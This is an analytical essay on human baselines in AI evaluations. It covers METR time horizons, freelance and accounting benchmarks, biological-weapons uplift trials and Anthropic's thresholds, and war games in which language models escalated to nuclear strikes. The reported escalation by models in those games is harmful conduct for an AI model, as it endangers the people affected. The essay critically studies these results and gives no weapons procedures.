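Suppose METR had hired better programmers who finished every task in half the time. Every *t* in the formula would become *t*/2. The models' successes and failures would stay the same, so the curve would fit as well as before if *h* became *h*/2, because log(*h*/2) − log(*t*/2) equals log *h* − log *t*. Every horizon would halve. This is what would happen to a series of models whose horizons double every seven months:

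| Model's release | Horizon with METR's times | Horizon if people took half as long |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| 7 months later | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 14 months later | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 21 months later | 8 hours | 4 hours |

Both columns double every seven months. The second is just one doubling behind, so each milestone comes seven months later.

Kwa and colleagues use the same reasoning to test a forecast. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take eight more doublings, or about 4.8 years at one doubling every 218 days. If the true horizon were half as long, the forecast date would be only 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by another 4.8 years.

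This only works if the error is the same for short and long tasks. It wasn't when METR calculated horizons from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of software problems with human times estimated by annotators. METR had people do four of the problems labelled as taking under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two problems labelled as taking one to four hours took between two and three. The estimates were therefore too short for three of the four easy problems but about right for the two harder ones.

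As a result, the older models, which could solve only easy problems, got horizons that were much too short. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the horizon grew about sixfold on METR's own tasks (from 6.4 to 39 minutes) and about 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified (from 50 seconds to 51 minutes). The horizon on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, half the doubling time on METR's tasks for models from 2024. Part of the difference may come from the problems themselves, but METR suspects that it comes from the estimated times, and the times it measured on six problems support this.

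ErnestScribbler looked for errors of this kind in METR's measured times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but an error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. No one has tested whether METR gave its harder tasks to its better baseliners, which would make the measured times for those tasks shorter than an ordinary professional would need. For example, if the eight-hour tasks in the table above would really take 16 hours, while the one-hour tasks are timed correctly, the models went through four doublings in 21 months instead of three, and the doubling time is a little over five months.

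A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Reading time may be part of the explanation. METR watched 50 of its recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

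### Tasks that take days

As models improved, METR ran out of tasks that the models couldn't do. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. With the new collection, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so the measured rate of progress also depends on the choice of tasks.

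A week later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because there are few very long tasks and the human times for them are more often guesses. METR later warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with those tasks.

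In November 2026 METR published results on new, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reporting time horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks were ones METR estimated would take people far longer than the old ones, so the 27-hour figure probably depends in part on assumed baselines. SWE-bench Verified is a reason for caution about such estimates, though six problems can't show how accurate METR's are. If METR's estimates were all twice as long as the true times, the best horizon would be 13.5 hours and models would reach 27 hours 3.6 months later,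 which would make little difference to most forecasts.

METR also added tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on them. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also designed new tests for AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The test-design result doesn't yet include a comparison with people. It would mean more if the same staff had also judged designs by human researchers, without knowing who wrote which, because many of those would probably not be useful either.

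Measuring how long experts take on long tasks is expensive, which helps explain why METR estimates those times instead. Kwa and colleagues value an expert's time at $143.61 an hour, based on an engineer's salary at Google. At that rate, one attempt at a 27-hour task costs about $3,900. If half of all attempts fail, METR needs about six attempts to get three successful times, at a cost of about $23,000 for one task and $700,000 for thirty. At the same failure rate, a task that takes a working month would cost about $144,000. The original study used 2,529 hours of human work in total, enough for only about 15 attempts at a one-month task. Long projects also tend to need grading by hand, and contractors have many more chances to get bored or take another job before they finish.

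METR has tried a cheaper method on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the human effort behind each improvement. The interviews and Claude's estimates both gave about 16 hours of work for each one-percent gain in speed. The contributors said most of their time went into ideas that didn't work, which an estimate based only on the finished improvements could easily miss. METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain. The agreement between the two methods is somewhat reassuring, but two people's memories and a language model's guess are much weaker evidence than a measured baseline.

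### When a professional's work is the standard

Software can check the answers to most of METR's tasks, but an employer also cares about the quality of the work. METR found that AI agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole than when it runs automatic tests. Some benchmarks therefore compare the finished product with a professional's.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

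This is enormous progress, and it doesn't depend on any guess about how long people take. It is less clear how far 41.3% is from human level. Although a person did the original work, people might not score 100% either, because a client who posted the same project again would get a different freelancer, whose work might not match the original.

Suppose the second freelancer is exactly as good as the first on average, and the evaluators can't tell which of two pieces of work is better on a share *q* of projects. Each freelancer wins half of the remaining projects, so the second does at least as well as the first on

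(1 − *q*)/2 + *q* = (1 + *q*)/2

of them. With no ties, the second freelancer scores 50%. With ties on 30% of projects, the score is 65%. The true figure might well be lower, because the first freelancer's work was good enough for a client to pay for, while a new one might misread the brief or never deliver. If that happened on one project in five, 65% would become 52%, and Claude Fable 5.2 would be 11 points behind a newly hired person instead of 59.

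These percentages are illustrative. Nobody seems to have published the real figure for the Remote Labor Index. Measuring it would require hiring a second group of freelancers for the same projects and having the same evaluators compare the results without knowing who made them. Until someone does this, the index can show which agent is best and how fast agents are improving, but not whether they are better or worse than the next person a client would hire.

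Two small hints in METR's data suggest that the human score would be well below 100%. The first is that only two of the four contractors' fixes in the table above were usable as they were. The second comes from RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems in METR's collection. People had eight hours for each problem, and a model passes if it reaches the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours. About half of those people would fall short of that average, unless a few extreme scores skew it. So o3's 40% pass rate in 2025 looks poor but was fairly close to a typical expert's. People could also use AI tools, so the average may be higher than they could have reached alone.

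### Twelve accountants

An October 2026 test of accountants shows how much a human baseline can change the meaning of a score. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes how Mercor, which supplies AI developers with expert work and data, hired 12 licensed accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from its own accounting benchmark. The accountants worked without AI on four scenarios about closing a company's books at the end of the month. In each, they had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and produce a table of results.

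| | Accountants | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | About 37% | 100% |
| Range of scores | 0% to about 90% | 100% on all 20 attempts |
| Time per attempt | Mostly 30 minutes to 3 hours | Under 10 minutes |
| Cost per correct item | $10.35 | $0.21 |

Before this test, someone looking at the scores of earlier models would probably have misjudged them. GPT-5 scored about 69% on these tasks, nearly twice the average accountant's score, but without that comparison it would seem to make far too many mistakes to work in accounting. OpenAI's o3 had already passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, when a reader who assumed that accountants would score 95% would have thought it was far behind.

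The 63% that accountants got wrong on Mercor's benchmark is not an estimate of how much of their ordinary work they get wrong. The tasks had become harder over time because the people writing them were trying to make AI models fail, and they ended up with hidden requirements that build on one another. If an accountant overlooks one invoice at the start and eight of the ten totals depend on it, the score is 20% for a single mistake. The participants also had no colleagues to ask and had never seen the companies' files before, like METR's contractors, whereas in an office somebody would probably notice the missing invoice.

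Choosing tasks that models fail usually makes people look better by comparison, as the filter for Humanity's Last Exam does. Here, though, newer models avoided the mistakes that the tasks were designed to draw from older models, while people still made them. The task writers had expected people to struggle, and predicted an average of 30% for junior accountants and 55% for mid-level ones. Barton calls the participants junior, but they had about five and a half years' experience on average, so some readers might compare them with the 55% prediction instead.

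Twelve people are a small sample, but that matters less than it did for SimpleBench because the gap is so large. Even the best accountant scored below Claude Opus 5. The small number of tasks is a bigger limitation. Running Claude 20 times shows that it solves these four scenarios reliably, but not how it would do on others. A model that could solve only half of all such scenarios would still solve all four in a random set about 6% of the time.

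Mercor also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells data and expert labour to the companies that build these models, and the study draws attention to its benchmark. Barton acknowledges many of the limitations and writes that the study doesn't show that accountants are replaceable, since it left out work like talking to clients and figuring out which questions to ask. It would still be good for somebody else to repeat the study with more scenarios and with accountants working on the books of companies they know.

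Mercor originally planned to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI help than a control group does without it. It had to drop that plan because the models alone already reached the maximum score, so an accountant with an AI assistant could at best have matched the assistant.

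## Biological weapons risk: expert scores and novice control groups

Uplift is the main measure in arguments about AI and biological weapons, because AI raises this risk only if it helps people do more than they could without it. If a student with a search engine would get just as far without the chatbot, the chatbot adds no danger, however well it answers questions about viruses. Researchers have used two human baselines to study this. They have given experts the same written questions as the models, and they have compared novices who have AI with novices who have only the ordinary internet.

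### Virologists and models on the same questions

The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 illustrated questions about fixing failed laboratory experiments. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer language model's results on the test.

Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, and virologists who hadn't seen them provided the human baseline. Each expert answered only questions in their own specialty. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and colleagues. The experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists, even within their specialties.

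The scoring makes 22% look worse than it is. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and a test-taker gets the point only by choosing all the true ones and none of the false ones. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, they get a question with *n* statements right with probability *qⁿ*. With six statements,

0.78⁶ ≈ 23% and 0.91⁶ ≈ 57%

These figures are close to the scores of the virologists and of Claude Mythos 5.1, which got 58% in September 2026. A 36-point gap on the test could therefore come from a gap of about 13 points in accuracy on single statements. Strict scoring is still defensible, since one piece of bad advice can ruin an experiment.

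The experts have an advantage because they get questions matched to their specialties, while a model has to answer everything. But the ban on asking colleagues hurts their scores, since that is probably the first thing a virologist would do when stuck.

These scores support a level claim about written questions, but they are weaker evidence of how much a model would help someone in a laboratory. In each question, a specialist has already chosen the relevant details and described them in the right terms. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter, and may not recognise a wrong answer. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, which the test doesn't measure. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a single question can underestimate a model's usefulness, because a real user can ask follow-up questions for hours and check one model against another.

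### Novices on the same questions

Zhang and colleagues gave the test to ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, who alternated between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. They averaged 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, slightly higher than the virologists. On a related test about human pathogens, AI raised their average from 10.4% to 41.3%, while experts scored 31.0%. On a third test, about molecular biology, experts scored higher than the novices with AI (32.5% versus 25.3%).

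Unlike the experts, the novices had ample time, so comparing the two groups probably makes the novices look better than they are. Comparing novices with and without AI is sounder, though only ten people took part.

Another 47 people did some of the eight sets of tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that, across all eight, AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate. That figure is an odds ratio, so it overstates the change if read as a ratio of scores. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times.

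On the molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the average of the novices who had AI. Those novices would have scored higher on average by copying the model's answers. Uplift on a written test can therefore mostly measure how well the model answers the questions on its own.

Uplift also depends on which sources the control group can access. For one long task about virus design, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the published paper it was based on, so the control group already had the most useful source. Novices scored 58.2% with the internet alone and 53.4% with AI.

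### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do physical laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use the internet either alone or with models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. About four in five participants were undergraduates.

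The participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

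| Outcome | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Hong and colleagues preregistered finishing the core tasks as the main outcome. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12.0% and 27.0%. All of these numbers were far too high, yet the internet-only group grew cells much more successfully than Hong and colleagues had expected. Without a control group, they would have had to judge the AI group against an assumed baseline that was much too high on one measure and much too low on another.

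The AI group could use o3, the model that had outscored 94% of virologists. So a model can outscore experts on written questions without making a detectable difference to whether novices finish the work.

### What the null result leaves open

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet-only group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, this means a success rate with AI between about 1.6% and 17%, so the data are compatible with AI cutting success by three quarters, having no effect, or more than doubling it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the internet-only group's 6.6%.

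Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them. The trial is therefore weak evidence against a doubling, though it is better evidence against a very large effect.

The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task 1.42-fold (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), but they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

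The difference in growing cells was just short of significant among all participants (*p* = 0.059) and significant among regular attenders (*p* = 0.025). Both values come from one-sided tests for an improvement, and a test that also allowed for AI making people worse would roughly double them. The comparison of regular attenders also excludes people who dropped out, which can upset the balance that random assignment created, although the two groups lost similar numbers.

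The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended unsuitable materials, especially in the cloning task, where participants had to assemble pieces of DNA. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because it's easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

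### Trials in developers' system cards

Developers run their own uplift trials and report them in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a trial in which PhD-level biologists had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

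| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists using Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group with only the internet, but that control group had just six people. The Opus 4.5 group did better than the Opus 4.6 group despite having the older model. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to use its 16 hours and the later groups had three, so the schedule or the choice of people may have shifted the average by about one failure. Anthropic had set its threshold for a notable result at fewer than 1.8 failures, and no group came close to it.

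Anthropic's trial is hard to compare with Hong and colleagues' because it tested trained biologists on a written plan, while theirs tested novices on physical work. A trained biologist can use advice that a novice wouldn't understand, but has less to gain from basic explanations. Anthropic warns that even a perfect protocol would leave a large gap between plan and execution.

Anthropic also asked ten PhD-level biologists to plan a catastrophic biological scenario with Mythos Preview, but describes no control group for this second trial. Expert graders judged how much the model had contributed, which meant guessing what the same people would have written without it. Such guesses can be unreliable. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people without AI became more convinced over time that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it was helping.

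Measured uplift also depends on which tools the baseline includes. Anthropic compares its models with what people could do using the tools of 2023. If it compared each new model with the one before, each increase might look small even as the total grew large. But the 2023 baseline doesn't show how much a new model adds to the danger, because people without it can still use last year's.

### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

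The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* would make these comparisons easier to check. It covers who took part, their scores with a measure of uncertainty, how much time they had and typically used, and how the testers motivated them. Poorly motivated experts produce a low baseline, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

Developers must also report any differences between the human test and the AI test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* does this for the test on human pathogens by explaining that the experts answered only questions tailored to their fields.

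A developer can justify omitting a human baseline by citing cost, legal limits, safety, or evidence that earlier models already far surpass experts. The developer must then offer another way to interpret the score. For example, a company might show that its model scores below a leading one, or a panel of specialists might agree on which scores would be worrying. *STREAM* warns that repeated comparisons between models can hide a dangerous absolute level of ability.

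All of this has to be in the model's own report, because *STREAM* gives no credit for details that appear only in another document. In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gives the virologists' average of 0.221 but refers readers to earlier cards for details of the test. *STREAM* judges only the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it honestly. It covers benchmarks, so meeting it isn't enough for an uplift trial.

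### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic uses such evidence to decide whether a model has crossed either of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. Hong and colleagues' participants resemble this group much more closely than PhD-level biologists do.

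Anthropic has applied safeguards without proof that a model crosses CB-1. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out a dangerous level of uplift, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). In September 2026 it wrote that it was still difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and it treated Mythos 5.1 as if it did. The safeguards include filters that check requests and responses in real time. Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the virologists' average, but models had been beating that average since 2025, so beating it no longer distinguished one generation from the next.

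The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons, and its definition changed during 2026. In April, it covered models that could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, this definition applied to many models that merely made such teams more productive. By September, a model met the threshold only if it could replace scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team could do without one of the world's few leading specialists. The baseline thus changed from the same team without AI to a team that has such a specialist.

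In a small exercise that bears on the new definition, Anthropic had five PhD-level biologists, each working with an expert on language models, plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others, and Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. With so few teams, that conclusion is shaky. There are ten ways to choose two teams out of five, so even if the specialist teams had taken the top two places, the chance of that happening by luck would have been 10%. Every team also had AI, so the exercise could test whether specialists using AI did better than generalists using it, but without a control group it couldn't show how much AI helped the generalists. Seven of nine participants said the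 task would have been impossible without the model, but that is another guess about an untested baseline.

A test of RNA sequence design has a better human baseline. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, had given it to 57 skilled people since 2018, with instructions to spend at most two or three hours. Models could use computing tools for two hours and were graded the same way. Mythos 5.1 scored above the 90th percentile of people at predicting how well sequences would work, and Anthropic concluded that the model matched top performers in the US labour market. Anthropic regards this ability as necessary but not sufficient for designing novel biological sequences.

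Anthropic nevertheless judged that Mythos 5.1 hadn't reached CB-2, mainly because experts who had tried to plan attacks with it reported few original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only a specialist would catch. They rated its help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert gave it a 4. These ratings compare the model with an imagined human adviser, and the chemists' disagreement shows how much the ratings depend on the rater. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic's judgment depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work.

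### Acting before the trials are finished

Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1's help with sensitive biology research even though it had judged the model below CB-2. It had done the same with Claude Mythos 5 in June. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* (2026) argues that developers are already making many decisions in this grey area, and proposes warning levels between the thresholds, based on how far AI removes particular bottlenecks. Trials like Hong and colleagues' could help set these levels, because they record the step at which each novice gets stuck.

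There is a good case for not waiting. Hong and colleagues' participants finished in August 2025, but the results did not appear until February 2026. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 43.8% for o3. A newer model might give fewer wrong DNA sequences, so the 2025 result can't establish that current models are safe. Hong and colleagues caution against using it as a worst-case estimate.

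Larger trials would be slower still. Researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. The 153 participants spent a total of about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, roughly nine times the human work in METR's original study of long tasks. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

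Yet without such trials, nobody knows how a benchmark score relates to risk. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% on the Virology Capabilities Test and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, but that difference of roughly ten points might double a novice's chance of success or leave it unchanged. A developer that controls access to its model can apply safeguards first and relax them if a trial finds little uplift, although this hinders the biologists it turns away in the meantime. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can't take them back if a trial later finds a large effect.

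## War games: language models and nuclear escalation

Whether an AI system would use nuclear weapons in a crisis is a question of propensity, so the human baseline is how often people would use them in the same crisis. In February 2026, news outlets reported that leading models used nuclear weapons in nearly every simulated crisis and lacked the reservations people have, but the study behind the reports had no human players.

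### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an action and privately chose the one it would actually take, without seeing the opponent's choice. The options came from a 30-step ladder based on the work of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. These are some of the steps, with numerical values the models never saw.

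| Value | Option |
|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 100 | All-out conventional war |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 350 | Threaten the opponent's forces with nuclear weapons |
| 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | Several tactical strikes |
| 850 | Target major cities and demand surrender |
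| 950 | Final warning before a strategic strike |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The side with the higher value gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points won the game. No model ever chose any of the eight options below zero, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming". But under these rules, a player who makes concessions loses territory to one who doesn't, and no victory condition takes deaths into account. The models could also see after every turn who had gained territory.

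The scenarios also encouraged escalation. One said that the enemy was about to launch, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Another mentioned the nuclear taboo, the norm against using these weapons, but said all options had to be considered when the alternative was national annihilation.

In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one model reached 450 or higher, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. In 16 (76%), at least one reached 850 or higher. In the one game without tactical nuclear use, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went past 125. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. To imitate accidents, the software sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one that was one to three steps higher. It raised GPT-5.2's choices of 725 in one game and 950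 in another to all-out war.

### How the 95% became a claim about people

Claude reached the tactical nuclear level in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* overstated this, reporting that all the models used tactical weapons repeatedly in nearly all simulations. OODA Loop's *AIs can’t stop recommending nuclear strikes in war game simulations* added a comparison with humans, saying that models appear willing to use nuclear weapons "without the same reservations humans have".

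King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), used the same percentage for a milder finding, that both sides made at least a nuclear signal in 95% of games. At least one side did so in every game.

The 95% for tactical use may also overstate how often a model decided to fire. The options at 850 and 950 are threats, but they count toward the 95% because they are above the 450 line. Payne mentions three occasions when a model made such a threat before anyone had used a weapon. If these came in three separate games with no later strike, a weapon was used in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%. Some of those strikes may also have been accidents, since a tactical strike is one step above a nuclear threat.

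Even 81% would be a lot, and Payne calls the rates "remarkably high" by historical standards. He contrasts the models' behavior with the nuclear taboo that human decision-makers have kept since 1945. He didn't have people play his game, so he is comparing models in a game with leaders in the real world.

### Leaders since 1945

No leader has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so any nuclear use by a language model in a war game looks reckless by comparison. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, describes the historical answer to whether US leaders would push the button as "an almost unqualified no".

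But Payne's games begin in the middle of a nuclear crisis, while real leaders have had eighty years of chances to stay out of one. Payne himself suggests that the taboo might be more fragile than it looks, because we have only seen crises that ended without nuclear use. There haven't been many of them, either. Suppose that leaders had faced ten crises as severe as those in his scenarios, with a 26% chance of nuclear use in each. The chance of getting through all ten would be

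0.74¹⁰ ≈ 5%

so ten peaceful endings wouldn't rule out a rate of about one in four. They would rule out anything close to 95%. The difficulty is that few leaders, if any, have been told that the enemy will launch within hours and that whoever strikes first will survive.

Leaders in a real crisis also know that people will die, while a player in a text game, human or machine, has no reason to think anyone will. Staged blackmail tests have the same problem.

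### Officials and experts in war games

Testing people in games removes that difference. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied declassified records of Cold War games played by senior US officials. The officials avoided nuclear attacks partly for fear of retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. They knew it was a game, so the lack of real stakes doesn't by itself lead people to use nuclear weapons.

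This is the best evidence for the view that the models lacked human restraint. But the officials' reasons would have mattered less in Payne's game. Players there lose forces and territory to retaliation, the warnings in the scenarios are mostly about looking weak, and a side that attacks with conventional weapons loses ground to one that uses nuclear weapons. An official might well have behaved differently under those rules.

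Experts' behaviour depends on the game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) describes games played in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. RAND's mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons in their game, while its social scientists were restrained in theirs. Emery attributes the difference mainly to the realism of the social scientists' game, which engaged the players' emotions. If so, a baseline taken from the mathematicians' game would make language models look fairly normal.

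It is hard to get a percentage for nuclear use from expert games. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, point out that organisers almost never repeat a traditional game with exactly the same scenario and starting conditions. Experts played a US–China war game 15 times, according to a report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024), but the study examined the military considerations behind nuclear use, not how likely it was. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players and found that fear of cyberattacks on nuclear systems created no immediate incentive to strike first. We can't infer from that finding how often the players would have used nuclear weapons in Payne's scenarios.

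### Ordinary players with nothing to lose

SIGNAL, an online game designed by Letchford and colleagues, has been played often enough to estimate a rate of nuclear escalation. Three players each run a fictional country for five rounds, and two of the countries have nuclear weapons. Players score points by building infrastructure, gaining resources and keeping their territory. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) analysed 425 games. The players came from a university laboratory, Amazon's marketplace for online work and a convenience sample.

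Reddie and Goldblum wanted to know whether adding smaller, more precise nuclear weapons makes nuclear use more likely. Their regression for games with only large weapons has a constant of 0.981, which implies that players used a nuclear weapon in

1 / (1 + *e*^−0.981) ≈ 73%

of those games. The rate with smaller weapons added was also about 73%. A separate regression implies that about 36% of nuclear-armed players were the first to use one, and with two such players per game, this gives the same figure.

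Ordinary people used nuclear weapons in nearly three quarters of these games. Some waited until the final round, when nobody could hit back. Excluding that round, the rate falls to 61% in games with only large weapons and 66% in games with both kinds.

Payne's games were also longer. They lasted 15.7 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 decisions per game. If every decision had a 9% chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, 95% of games would include at least one (1 − 0.91³¹). In a five-round game with two nuclear players, there are ten turns on which someone could strike, and the same 9% would produce nuclear use in only

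1 − 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 61%

of games. SIGNAL's players reached 73%. By this crude measure, they were no more restrained than the models.

I don't put much weight on the exact numbers, because a SIGNAL player can take several actions in a round, strikes tend to provoke other strikes, and the two games have different rules. But they show that the gap between 95% and 73% is smaller than it looks, and that "nearly every game" partly reflects how long the games lasted.

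A bigger question is whether these players are the right people to study. Letchford and colleagues acknowledge that SIGNAL lacks the immersion of a realistic war game and the professional policymakers who often take part in one. According to Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war*, RAND researchers objected that only experts' choices are informative about international conflict. Reddie replied that they might be right, but that their theory was testable and they had no data for it. In SIGNAL, nuclear use was not clearly more or less common in games with more players who had worked in national security, though few of these players can have been as senior as Pauly's officials.

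The public and policymakers may also have different attitudes toward nuclear use. The Belfer Center's announcement of a talk by Pauly, *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, notes that recent research casts doubt on whether the American public has a norm against using nuclear weapons, but that the public doesn't make these decisions.

The human baseline also depends on how researchers ask the question. Reddie and Goldblum surveyed 208 people about similar crises and let them recommend as many responses as they liked. The regressions imply that 33% of people with only large nuclear weapons included nuclear use among their recommendations, as did 64% of those who also had smaller ones. Only about 9% and 15%, respectively, ranked it first. People would seem far more cautious than the models if judged by their first choices, and only somewhat more cautious if judged by everything they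 recommended.

To test whether models are less restrained than people in war games, we should compare them with people playing the same game. Senior officials are a better comparison than online workers for a model that advises a government. The record since 1945 would be the right baseline for a model that made real decisions about nuclear weapons, but we would need to know how the model behaved when it believed the weapons were real.

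### Experts and models in the same crisis

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave people and models the same crisis. They divided 214 people with military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. In the first of two moves, the team set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the team planned a response after the weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia.

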